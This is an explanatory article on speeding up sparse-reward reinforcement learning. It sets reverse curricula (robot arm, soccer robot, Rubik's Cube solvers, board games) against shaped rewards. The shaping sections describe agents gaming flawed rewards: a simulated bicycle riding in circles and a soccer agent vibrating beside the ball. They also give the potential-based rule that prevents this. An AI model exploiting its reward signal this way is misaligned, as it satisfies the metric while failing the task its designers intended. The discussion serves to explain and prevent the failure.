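# Starting reinforcement-learning agents near the goal: learning speed, risks, and the comparison with shaped rewards

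## Two ways to help an agent that rarely finds the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer specifies a reward for each outcome, not the correct actions, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers have used it to train agents to play Atari games, make simulated bodies walk and move objects with robot arms. It works poorly when the reward is rare, because an agent that never collects any has nothing to learn from.

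A robot arm that has to put a ring on a peg illustrates the difficulty. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with seven degrees of freedom on this task. The *state* at each moment is roughly the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the ring. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, a set of commands to the motors, and the physics of the arm then determines the next state, perhaps with some chance involved. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In modern work a neural network usually computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which begins in a start state and runs until the ring is on the peg, the attempt fails or time runs out. The *start-state distribution* gives the probability that an episode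 begins in each state. For instance, the ring might be equally likely to start at any position within the arm's reach.

Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the *return*. Many algorithms weight later rewards less, by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the only reward is a 1 for finishing, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Success after 50 steps gives a return of about 0.61, and success after 100 steps about 0.37, so a faster policy scores higher. Without discounting, the expected return from a start state is the probability of getting the ring onto the peg from there. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return.

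All of this assumes that the reward describes the task accurately. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Edinburgh, quote the field's working assumption, the "reward hypothesis", that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. On that view, changing the reward changes the goal, so it matters whether a training aid changes the reward or something else.

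### No signal before the first success

*Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* (Florensa, 2017), an article for general readers, describes the most natural reward for the ring task as 1 when the ring is at the bottom of the peg and 0 everywhere else. This is a *sparse reward*, which the agent gets only for completing the task. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, which almost never lifts the ring over the top of the peg, lines it up and slides it down.

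The arm was trained with a policy-gradient method, which improves the policy in small steps. After a batch of episodes, such a method typically subtracts the current policy's average return from the same start from each episode's return. It then makes the episode's actions more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. When the arm always fails from a given start, each return and the average are both 0, so the difference is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The policy also doesn't change when the arm always succeeds, because each return and the average are both 1. Florensa calls both sorts of episode "wasted".

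Algorithms that learn values have the same problem. They estimate the return to expect from each state and correct each estimate using the one for the next state, so value spreads backwards from the goal. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a simulated learner that had to perform a sequence of actions, where a "reinforcement wave" ran from the last action to the first. Such a wave cannot start until the learner has reached the goal once.

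A model from research on animal learning illustrates how long the wait can last. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) considers an animal that must perform $l$ behaviours in the right order, choosing each from a repertoire of $m$. Only one choice is correct at each step, and any mistake sends the animal back to the beginning. Guessing the whole sequence takes about $m^l$ attempts. With ten behaviours to choose from, that is 10,000 attempts for four steps and 100 million for eight.

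The time in that calculation grows exponentially largely because a mistake sends the animal back to the beginning. If a mistake costs only time and the animal keeps its place, Enquist and colleagues get $ml(l+1)/2$ time steps, which is 100 for the four-step task. A robot arm probably falls between these two cases, since one wrong movement seldom ends an attempt but can knock the ring a long way off course. The exponential figure still explains why waiting for luck becomes impractical as tasks get longer, but it isn't an estimate for any particular robot.

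### Moving the start, or adding rewards

One remedy is to change where episodes begin. If the ring starts almost at the bottom of the peg, even random movements will sometimes finish the task. The agent then collects some reward and learns to succeed from there. Next, episodes begin a little farther away, at states from which a few good or lucky movements lead to states the policy can already handle. Repeating this moves the start outwards until the arm succeeds from ordinary positions. This *reverse curriculum* leaves the reward unchanged, but it requires a *reset*, the ability to put the arm and the ring into a chosen state at the start of an episode. That is easy in a simulator but usually not in the physical world. The version that Florensa and colleagues built also needs one example of a state in which the task is complete.

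In the animal-learning model, an animal that starts one step from the reward has ten behaviours to try, so it needs about ten attempts to find the right one. Once it has learned that step, it can start two steps away and again has only ten behaviours to try, because it already knows the last step. If one rewarded success were enough to learn each step, the four-step task would take about 40 attempts instead of 10,000, and the eight-step task about 80. Enquist and colleagues find that learning time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence when the animal is trained this way, and with the square of the length when it enters the task at random points. Easy starts can also occur naturally. For example, a squirrel that occasionally finds a hazelnut with a cracked shell can practise the final prying movement before it has mastered the biting.

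Savings of this kind depend on whether the time spent on easier tasks is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of such methods by Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), separates comparisons that include this time from those that leave it out. An agent can seem to learn the full task very quickly if the comparison ignores weeks of practice on easy versions.

The other remedy doesn't change where the agent starts, but adds a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for apparent progress. For the ring, the obvious choice is a reward that rises as the centre of the ring gets closer to the bottom of the peg. Every movement then produces a signal, even the clumsy movements of an untrained arm. But to get onto the peg, the ring must first go up and over the top, which takes it farther from the bottom and so lowers the reward. Florensa and colleagues report that an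 arm trained on this reward puts the ring down next to the peg and never learns to lift it.

They were proposing the alternative to shaped rewards, and plain distance is a crude choice of shaped reward. Measuring distance along the route over the top of the peg would avoid this flaw. But someone has to think of that, and the failures are not always so easy to foresee. The standard example is an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one class of shaping rewards, built from differences in a score between successive states, is safe in that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

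The word *shaping* causes some confusion because it is older than machine learning and has a broader meaning. It comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when he taught a pigeon to bowl (Peterson, 2004, *A day of great illumination*). *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of training in captive animals, gives the usual definition: "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". The trainer rewards rough attempts at first and then only closer ones, so shaping changes what earns the reward.

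Animal trainers also change where the animal starts. In *backward chaining*, they teach the last behaviour of a sequence first. The University of Central Arkansas' *Chaining*, a page of teaching material, describes a chicken that learned to run around a baseball diamond through what is in effect a reverse curriculum. The trainers first put it on third base and gave it grain for reaching home plate. When it did that reliably, they put it on second base, and so on around the diamond. In forward chaining, trainers keep the start fixed and change the reward, so that at first the animal is rewarded for just the first step of the sequence.

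In strict usage, *chaining* and *shaping* mean different things, but many writers use *shaping* for both. Tong and colleagues use it for any training that leads an animal through simpler tasks to a hard one. In machine learning, "reward shaping" usually refers only to shaping in the strict sense. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) defines it as a technique "inspired by animal training" that provides supplemental rewards to make a problem easier to learn.

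### Why moving the start leaves the optimal policy alone

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. If episodes begin in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$, the policy's overall score is the average

$$J_\rho(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s)\, V^\pi(s).$$

In the standard setting, where the agent observes the full state, there is a policy $\pi^*$ that does at least as well as every other policy from every state, so $V^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ for all $s$ and all $\pi$. In each state, it picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming the best possible play afterwards, and this choice doesn't depend on the start-state distribution. With a hard time limit, the best action can depend on the time left, so the state must include the clock. Because probabilities are never negative, multiplying each inequality by $\rho(s)$ and adding them up gives $J_\rho(\pi^*)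 \ge J_\rho(\pi)$, so $\pi^*$ is best under any start-state distribution $\rho$.

The same step fails when the reward changes, because extra reward alters $V^\pi(s)$ itself, by different amounts for different policies. A policy that was second-best can then become the best.

Training, however, aims to produce a policy that is best under the *training* starts. That policy is also best under the real starts if two conditions hold.

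The training starts must include every state where real episodes can begin. Suppose a policy is optimal under the training distribution but does worse than $\pi^*$ from some state in that distribution. Then $\pi^*$ would score higher on average, which is a contradiction. So the policy must be optimal from every state where training episodes begin and every state it passes through afterwards. This doesn't guarantee that it is optimal from any other state. If training always began with the ring already threaded on the peg, a policy of always pushing down would be optimal, but from beside the peg it would push the ring into the table. Florensa and colleagues require the two distributions to have the same support, meaning the same set of states with non-zero probability, though this direction of the argument only requires the training starts to include all the real ones. A reverse curriculum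 deliberately breaks this condition in its early stages and meets it only once the starts have spread far enough.

The policy must also be able to represent the best action in every state. Suppose a camera cannot distinguish a ring held above the peg from one lying beside it, and a single movement decides the episode. The right movement is down if the ring is above the peg and up if it is beside it, but the policy has to respond the same way in both cases. If 80% of training episodes begin above the peg, the best available policy is to always move down. If 80% of real episodes begin beside the peg, that policy succeeds in only 20% of them, while always moving up would succeed in 80%. Changing the starts therefore changed the best policy, even though the training starts covered every state. A neural network that is too small for its task must similarly do worse in some states to do better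 in others, and the start-state distribution determines which ones.

Both conditions concern exactly optimal policies, which training seldom reaches. For policies that are only nearly optimal, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives bounds on the loss.

### Other aids

Researchers also compare reverse curricula with three other ways of getting past a sparse reward.

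An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching states or trying actions that the agent has rarely encountered, whether or not they bring it closer to the goal. It therefore changes the reward, and Florensa lists it among the additions that his simulated robots did not use.

*Imitation* trains the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of successful attempts, often by a person. Somebody must already be able to do the task, which is a stronger requirement than having a single example of the finished state.

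*Hindsight relabelling* stores a failed attempt as a success at reaching a different goal. If the ring ended up on the table, the algorithm replays the episode as though that spot had been the goal. This works only if the learner takes the goal as an input. Because early attempts tend to end in places that are easy to reach, Narvekar and colleagues count the method as a curriculum too, one that runs forwards from the start.

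## A soccer robot and the Rubik's Cube, where the distance to the goal is known

A reverse curriculum needs a way to tell which states are close to the goal. For a ring and a robot arm, this takes some work to figure out, but in other tasks the designer has a usable measure from the start. The goal looks larger to a soccer robot when the robot is closer to it. A Rubik's Cube scrambled with three turns is at most three turns from solved. In such tasks, one can calculate how much a good choice of starting states saves and how much that saving depends on the task.

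### Learning from Easy Missions

In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Asada, Noda and colleagues taught a small radio-controlled vehicle to shoot a ball into a goal. Its only sensor was an onboard video camera. The vehicle had no information about the goal's location, the ball's weight or how its motors made it move.

They sorted every camera image into one of 319 states, by combining 11 states for the ball with 29 for the goal. The ball could appear at the left, centre or right of the image and look small, medium or large, which made nine states. Two more covered a ball lost from view to the left or right. The goal had 27 visible states, because its orientation also counted, plus the same two for a lost goal. Each of the robot's two motors could run forward, run backward or stop, which gave nine commands. The states were so coarse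 that a single command often didn't change the state, so the robot repeated the command until it did, and the whole run counted as one action.

The robot received a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and 0 otherwise. Asada and colleagues accepted that a reward based on distance would make learning much faster, but thought it would be hard to keep the robot from settling on locally optimal behaviour.

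The learning algorithm was *Q-learning*, which keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The number estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the algorithm makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. All the numbers start at 0. With the discount factor of 0.8 that they used, a shot that always scores ends up with a value of 1, the action before it with 0.8, and an action nine steps before the shot with about 0.13. The choice of discount affected how the robot played. At 0.999 the simulated robot took many steps to make sure of its shot, and at 0.6 it shot at once.

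At first, the robot and the ball could start anywhere on a simulated field. The robot nearly always drove over the field line without scoring, and the learning had not converged after a week of computing on a workstation of the time.

Their remedy, *Learning from Easy Missions*, sorts the starts into sets by one visible feature, such as the size of the goal in the image. The set $S_1$ contains every state in which the goal looks large, wherever the ball is, $S_2$ those in which it looks medium-sized, and $S_3$ those in which it looks small. Training begins with starts in $S_1$ and moves on to $S_2$ once the estimates for $S_1$ have settled. The robot acts at random during training, which Q-learning permits because its update uses the best action in the next state, whichever action the robot then takes.

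To decide when the estimates had settled, they added up how much the best value in each state of the set had changed over an interval $\Delta t$, and moved on once

$$\sum_{s \in S_k} \left| \max_a Q_t(s,a) - \max_a Q_{t-\Delta t}(s,a) \right| < \alpha\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \sum_{s \in S_k} \max_a Q_t(s,a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, the fraction $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is a quarter. If the learning rate is also a quarter, the robot moves on when the values in the set change by less than about 6% of their total. A robot that has never scored does not move on, because all its values are 0 and so both sides of the inequality are equal.

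In the simulation, the starts moved from $S_1$ to $S_2$ after about 1.5 million time steps and from $S_2$ to $S_3$ after about 4.7 million, which is about 43 hours of play at 33 milliseconds a step. The sum of the best values over all three sets rose far higher than it did for a robot that started at arbitrary positions. This comparison includes the time the robot spent on easy starts, but it uses value estimates rather than goals scored.

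They also ran the training without the later stages. A robot that only ever started where the goal looked large ended with slightly lower values than one that went through all three sets of starts, but much higher values than one that started anywhere. Because it acted at random, it often wandered away from the goal and so practised from farther away too. Most of the gain therefore came from starting near the goal, and the later stages added a little. When they ordered the starts by the position of the ball instead (centre before left or right), the extra stage mattered even less.

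The real robot ran the policy learned in simulation, without any further learning on the field. In almost 100 tests it scored about 60% of the time, about 20 percentage points below the simulated result. Asada and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the ball, which was off-balance and rolled unpredictably, and then to errors in the image processing, which got the state completely right only about 60% of the time. The robot could not score at all when it stood between the ball and the goal.

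Hand-written controllers did as well as the learned policy or better. One that used measurements of the camera and wheels scored 98.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the learned policy, though it took more steps. A student who had watched the simulated robot for a long time wrote a short list of rules that scored about as often as the learned policy, in about 10% fewer steps. The experiment is evidence that easy starts made learning feasible in 1996, when learning without them had not converged after a week. It does not show that learning was the best way to build this robot.

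Asada and colleagues also argued that putting the starting states in a partly wrong order slows learning but cannot make the final result worse. This fits the general argument that changing the start does not change the optimal policy, but it carries the same proviso about what the agent can observe. The state "the goal looks small" covered a large area of the field, so its value is an average over the places from which the robot happened to see a small goal. Those places depend partly on where its episodes began.

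### Is the saving really exponential?

Asada and colleagues claimed that easy starts cut the learning time from exponential to almost linear in the size of the state space. Their argument resembles the animal-learning model, with a chain of $k$ states that leads to the goal and $m$ possible actions in each. A first success takes up to $m^k$ tries and teaches Q-learning only the last step. The step before that takes up to another $m^{k-1}$ tries, and so on:

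$$m^k + m^{k-1} + \dots + m \quad\text{without easy starts, against}\quad m \times k \quad\text{with them.}$$

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and any error ends the episode. Random search needs about $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ episodes for a first success, and the full sum comes to 2,097,150. With a reverse curriculum, each new choice takes about two episodes, so the whole task takes about 40 if one success is enough to fix a choice permanently.

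The near-linear growth depends on the agent mastering each stage before the start moves, which the rule for shifting is meant to ensure. Suppose the agent moves on when it makes each learned choice correctly only 95% of the time. By the time it practises the first of the 20 choices, it gets through the other 19 with probability $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38, and a success takes about five episodes instead of two. At 80% reliability, a success takes about 139 episodes.

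As in the animal-learning model, the exponential also depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. In a plain corridor 20 cells long, where a wrong choice moves the agent back only one cell, a random walk from the closed end reaches the goal in about $20^2 = 400$ steps. If the agent learns only one more cell each time it reaches the goal, as in Q-learning, it needs about 3,060 steps to learn the whole corridor. Moving the start back one cell at a time reduces this only to about 590, because the agent still wanders whenever it makes a wrong choice. Placement therefore speeds up learning by a factor of about five here, compared with about 50,000 in the task where every error is fatal.

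Asada and colleagues tested their claim on a square grid of $n \times n$ cells with the goal in one corner. The agent could move in four directions, but a quarter of its moves left it in place. An episode ended when it reached the goal or stepped off the grid. The farthest cell was $k = 2(n-1)$ moves from the goal. Without easy starts, search time rose more and more steeply with $k$, whether the agent began in the far corner or at random, and they interpreted this as exponential growth. With easy starts, search time rose almost linearly.

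The straight line is plausible over the range they tried, but "exponential" is doubtful. An agent that moves at random from the far corner reaches the goal before it steps off the grid with probability 1 in 7 on a 2 × 2 grid, about 1 in 22 on a 3 × 3 grid and about 1 in 54 on a 4 × 4 grid. On larger grids the probability falls roughly with the fourth power of the side, which gives about 1 in 16,000 on a 20 × 20 grid, where $k$ is 38. If each of those 38 moves had been a choice between two options, with no way to recover from a wrong choice, the probability would have been 1 in 275 billion. A fourth-power curve looks much like an exponential on a small plot, but easy starts can save far less training under it.

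"Size" can mean the number of states or the distance to the goal. These are the same in a chain, but the grid has about $k^2/4$ cells. Because the shifting rule required at least one attempt for each cell in a set, the time cannot stay proportional to $k$ as the grid grows.

The same paper also gives a more general but weaker result, in which the learning time for $n$ states is on the order of $e^n$ without easy starts and $m\,e^{n/m}$ with them, where $m$ now stands for the number of ordered sets. With 30 states and three sets, that is about 66,000 instead of 10 trillion. But with three sets, the time still grows by a factor of $e$ with every three states added. It grows linearly only if the designer can add sets in proportion to the number of states. The soccer robot had three sets, so even by the paper's own formula its learning time was not linear in the number of states. Its task lay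 somewhere between the corridor and the unforgiving sequence of choices, because missing the ball only delayed the robot but crossing the field line ended the attempt.

### Scrambling a solved cube

The Rubik's Cube allows a much finer ordering. It has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, only one of which is solved. Each of the six faces can make a quarter-turn in either direction, which gives twelve moves, and any position can be solved in at most 26 quarter-turns. An agent that starts from scrambled cubes may turn the faces forever without solving the cube, and so never collect a reward. But turning the faces of a solved cube a few times produces an easy position, and this can be repeated as often as needed.

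McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, built a solver called DeepCube on this idea. They started from the solved cube, made a series of random turns and kept every position along the way as a training example. For each example the program tried all twelve moves and used a neural network to estimate the value of the positions they led to. The target for the example's own value was the best of

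$$R(s') + V(s')$$

over the twelve next positions $s'$, where $R$ is 1 for the solved cube and −1 for anything else. The same network also learned to predict which move had given the best result. One turn from the solved cube, the target includes a real reward from the first iteration. Farther out it consists at first of the network's own untrained guesses, and becomes informative only as better values spread outwards.

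DeepCube trained on about 8 billion cubes in 44 hours on a machine with three graphics processors. To solve a new cube, it ran a tree search, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, until it reached the solved state. It solved all 640 heavily scrambled test cubes within an hour each, with a median of 10 minutes and 30 moves. Earlier learned solvers were reliable only up to about five moves from the solved state. On 100 cubes scrambled with only 15 turns, DeepCube found a shortest solution 74% of the time. A conventional program based on the mathematics of the cube solved each of the 640 cubes in under a second, with solutions of about the same length.

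A year later, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, presented DeepCubeA, which learned a single quantity, the number of moves still needed. With $J(s)$ for the network's estimate and $A(s,a)$ for the position that move $a$ leads to, the update is

$$J'(s) = \min_a \left(1 + J(A(s,a))\right), \qquad J(\text{solved}) = 0.$$

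A cube is one move farther from solved than the closest position it can reach in one move. Training used 10 billion examples and took 36 hours.

At test time, DeepCubeA used a form of A* search, a standard method for finding short paths. The search gives each position a score of $\lambda g + h$, where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is the network's estimate of the moves remaining, and explores the positions with the lowest scores first. A $\lambda$ below 1 makes path length count for less and usually speeds up the search. For the cube, Agostinelli and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.6$ and explored 10,000 positions at a time.

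DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes. 60.3% of its solutions were as short as possible, 36.4% were two moves too long, and 3.3% were four moves too long. It also found shortest solutions for the three known positions that are 26 moves from the goal, the maximum distance. These results relied heavily on the search as well as the network, with the search examining millions of positions for a typical cube. As with the soccer robot, a specialised hand-built program did better. It found a shortest solution every time, in about 2 seconds on average against DeepCubeA's 24, though it needed 182 gigabytes of tables and detailed knowledge of the cube's mathematics.

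The method needs a known goal state, an exact model of what each move does and a way to run the moves backwards. Reversing moves is easy on the cube because every turn has an opposite. It is harder in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Agostinelli and colleagues generated their Sokoban examples by starting from finished puzzles and letting the player pull. The trained program then solved all 1,000 test puzzles by pushing.

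### Coverage and order

Agostinelli and colleagues trained DeepCubeA on cubes scrambled with a random number of turns between 1 and 30, with each number equally likely from the first iteration to the last. DeepCubeA therefore didn't follow a staged curriculum like the soccer robot's, although Gizmodo reported that its scrambles became more complicated as training progressed. The network still learned to solve lightly scrambled cubes before heavily scrambled ones, because accurate estimates could only spread outwards from the solved state.

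The training examples therefore have to include easy ones, but they don't have to be in order. This works because of the proportions. A thirtieth of the 10 billion examples, more than 300 million, were a single turn from solved, and there are only twelve such positions. If the examples had been drawn uniformly from all the positions of the cube, the chance that even one of the 10 billion would be a single turn from solved would be about 3 in a billion. Drawing uniformly over distances is therefore very different from drawing uniformly over states. This difference may also explain why the soccer robot failed when it started anywhere on the field, even though some of those starting places were near the goal.

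The task with 20 choices shows roughly how much coverage and order each help. Suppose every episode begins at one of the 20 positions, chosen at random. The agent learns nothing from most episodes, because they begin too far back or at choices it already knows. About one in 20 adds a newly learned choice, and the whole task takes about 430 episodes. Coverage alone therefore reduces the total from 2 million episodes to 430, and putting the starts in order reduces it to 40. The saving from order grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the task, so order is useful when episodes are hard to produce. It is much less useful when a computer can generate billions of examples in a day and a half.

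DeepCubeA's training still had some order. It computed its training targets from a frozen copy of the network, checked the training error every 5,000 iterations, and replaced the copy only if the error had fallen below a threshold. When Agostinelli and colleagues replaced the copy at every iteration instead, performance stopped improving after a while and training sometimes became unstable. The threshold controlled the targets roughly as the shifting rule of Asada and colleagues controlled the starts, since the program had to learn the current stage well before building on it.

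DeepCube had run into the same problem and handled it differently, giving each example a weight of one divided by its number of scrambling turns. A cube scrambled with 20 turns therefore counted a twentieth as much as one scrambled with a single turn. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration* (McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2019), a revised account of the work, reports that training often diverged after several iterations without this weighting and never did with it. The experiments show that training can succeed without lengthening the scrambles in stages, but not whether stages would have made it faster, because neither solver was compared with a version that used them.

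Later solvers have kept the scrambling but changed what the network learns from it. According to *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), training a network on random scrambles from the solved state is enough for near-optimal solutions, with a better trade-off than DeepCubeA's. Chervov's *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Rubik's Cubes* reports shortest solutions for over 98% of cubes, compared with DeepCubeA's 60.3%, and up to 8.5 times less training than the most efficient competitor.

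### Learning board games from the end

Board games have no single solved position to scramble. Chess, for example, has an enormous number of final positions, and the players cannot know beforehand which one a game will reach. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, West, Maire and colleagues (2019) therefore played games from the normal start and chose afterwards which positions to learn from. They call this an *end-game-first* curriculum.

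Their programs followed AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Such a program uses a neural network to guide a tree search, and trains the network on the moves the search selected and the result of the game. Early in training, this wastes computation because the search seldom reaches the end of the game from the first move, so its selections depend only on an untrained network's estimates. Near the end of the game, the search does find wins and losses, and the network can learn from these actual outcomes.

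West and colleagues tried the idea on Reversi and on a reduced version of Racing Kings, a chess variant in which the first king to cross the board wins. In Racing Kings, the program first learned from only the last 10% of each game, then from the last third, and then from more in steps until it used whole games after 1,000 epochs (passes through the stored positions). The Reversi schedule began with the last 25% and reached whole games after 500 epochs. To save time, the program played random moves without search in the part of each game it would not learn from.

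They ran each experiment three times and measured the share of games won against a fixed opponent. In both games, the program with the curriculum was ahead early in training for the same computing time, partly because it skipped some searches. But it was also ahead after the same number of training steps, a comparison that the time saved on searches doesn't affect, so the late positions were better training material. For the same number of games played, the two programs did about equally well in most of the comparisons, even though the one with the curriculum had discarded much of each game, so the discarded openings had evidently contained little of use.

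The ordinary program caught up with the curriculum program in every experiment, and in Racing Kings it did so while both still had room to improve. In some Racing Kings runs, the curriculum program also got worse for a while around the last schedule changes. West and colleagues had chosen the schedules more or less by hand, and they suspected that changing a schedule too slowly or too abruptly can lose its early gains. A slow schedule keeps the network on a small part of the game for too long and discards openings it could already learn from. They proposed tying the schedule to the distance from which the program's search can reliably reach the end of the game, but did not test this.

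They also warned about reverse curricula that start the agent beside a known goal state. They argued that if a task has several distinct goals and all the training starts lie near one of them, the agent will overfit to that goal and neglect the others, but they ran no experiment to test this. The Rubik's Cube avoids the problem because it has only one solved state, and the soccer robot largely avoids it because its easy starts included every angle from which the goal looked large. The problem can arise in a maze with two exits. If the starts spread outwards from the east exit alone, the agent will already know a long route to the east exit by the time it first starts beside the west exit, and unless it explores enough to find the nearer exit, it will walk the whole length of the maze.

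## The bicycle that rode in circles and the rule for safe extra rewards

An extra reward for apparent progress needs no resets, because the designer only has to write a formula. But the agent may learn to collect the extra reward and never finish the task.

The best-known example is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which an agent had to learn to balance and then ride to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing part for Danish readers. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the position and movement of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle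 fell over. None of its first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. Averaged over 40 agents, it took about 500 falls to learn to stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

The agent learned to balance without a shaping reward, even though the only signal came at the end of a ride. An untrained rider falls over almost at once, so every early attempt ends in a penalty that the agent can learn from. But a wobbling rider hardly ever reaches a goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards it. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards for the roughly half of each lap spent heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away, so every lap added to its total.

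Later accounts sometimes give a different cause for the circling. In *Shaping*, a set of Brown University lecture slides, Parr (2024) blames an extra reward for balancing, which is not the mistake Randløv and Alstrøm described. But a balancing reward could have the same effect, since an agent that earns a reward for every second upright has little reason to finish the ride.

Ng, Harada and Russell gave a second example, a simulated soccer player whose designers added a reward for touching the ball, a necessary step toward scoring. As Parr retells it, the agent stayed beside the ball and "vibrated", touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

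In both cases the learning algorithm worked and found behaviour that earned a lot of reward. The fault was in the reward, unlike in cases where an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

### How a loop comes to beat the goal

The fault is easy to calculate on a circular track whose only exit leads to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every clockwise step, since the exit lies clockwise from the start. An agent that rides past the exit and keeps going clockwise gains 2 per step. After 50 steps it has earned as much as the goal would have given it, and after 1,000 steps it has earned 2,000. Without a time limit, the agent always does better to keep circling than to leave. With a time limit, the best policy is to circle until just before time runs out and then take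 the exit.

The bicycle's loop earned reward more slowly. With the same numbers, a bicycle gains 2 points per step while it heads towards the goal and loses 1 per step while it heads away. That averages half a point per step, so it takes 200 steps to earn 100 points, but the total can still grow without limit.

Discounting can hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tight loop that averages half a point per step is worth about $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, less than riding to the goal. At 0.999, the same loop is worth about 500, more than a nearby goal. A designer could try to choose reward sizes that make every loop worth less than reaching the goal, but this requires knowing every loop the agent might find, and Parr calls it tricky in practice.

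### The potential-based rule

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* solves the problem by making the agent pay back its bonuses when it loses ground. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's own discount factor.

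Suppose the circular track has 12 positions and there is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. The designer can still set the potentials to 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 33, which gives the agent a bonus of 3 for each of the first eleven clockwise steps. The twelfth step takes the agent from a potential of 33 back to 0, a penalty of 33. The bonuses and the penalty add up to zero, so a full lap has a total reward of −12, as it did without them. The same happens on any loop, because the agent ends with the potential it started with.

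The discount factor must appear in the formula because a later loss counts for less than an earlier gain. If two neighbouring states have potentials 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, stepping up gives a reward of 0.99. Stepping back down gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two cancel. If the designer leaves out the $\gamma$, stepping up gives 1 and stepping back still gives −0.99 after discounting, so the agent gains 0.01 from every round trip. Parr notes that people sometimes skip the discount.

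Over a whole episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, all the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In the discounted return, the potential of each state between the first and last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ approaches zero. The policy doesn't affect where the episode starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, and a policy that was best before is still best.

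Ng, Harada and Russell proved this through the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the exact value that Q-learning's $Q(s,a)$ estimates, and $R$ for the task's own reward. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states $s'$. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and on the right also add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$:

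$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F(s,s')} + \gamma \max_{a'} \left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose reward is $R + F$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of the values. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so $Q^* - \Phi$ must be the optimal values of the shaped task. (The undiscounted case needs an extra assumption, that every policy eventually reaches the end.) In each state, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

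The same shift applies to every policy. If a policy's return is 5 below the best possible in the shaped task, it is also 5 below the best possible in the original task. A policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal in the original task too.

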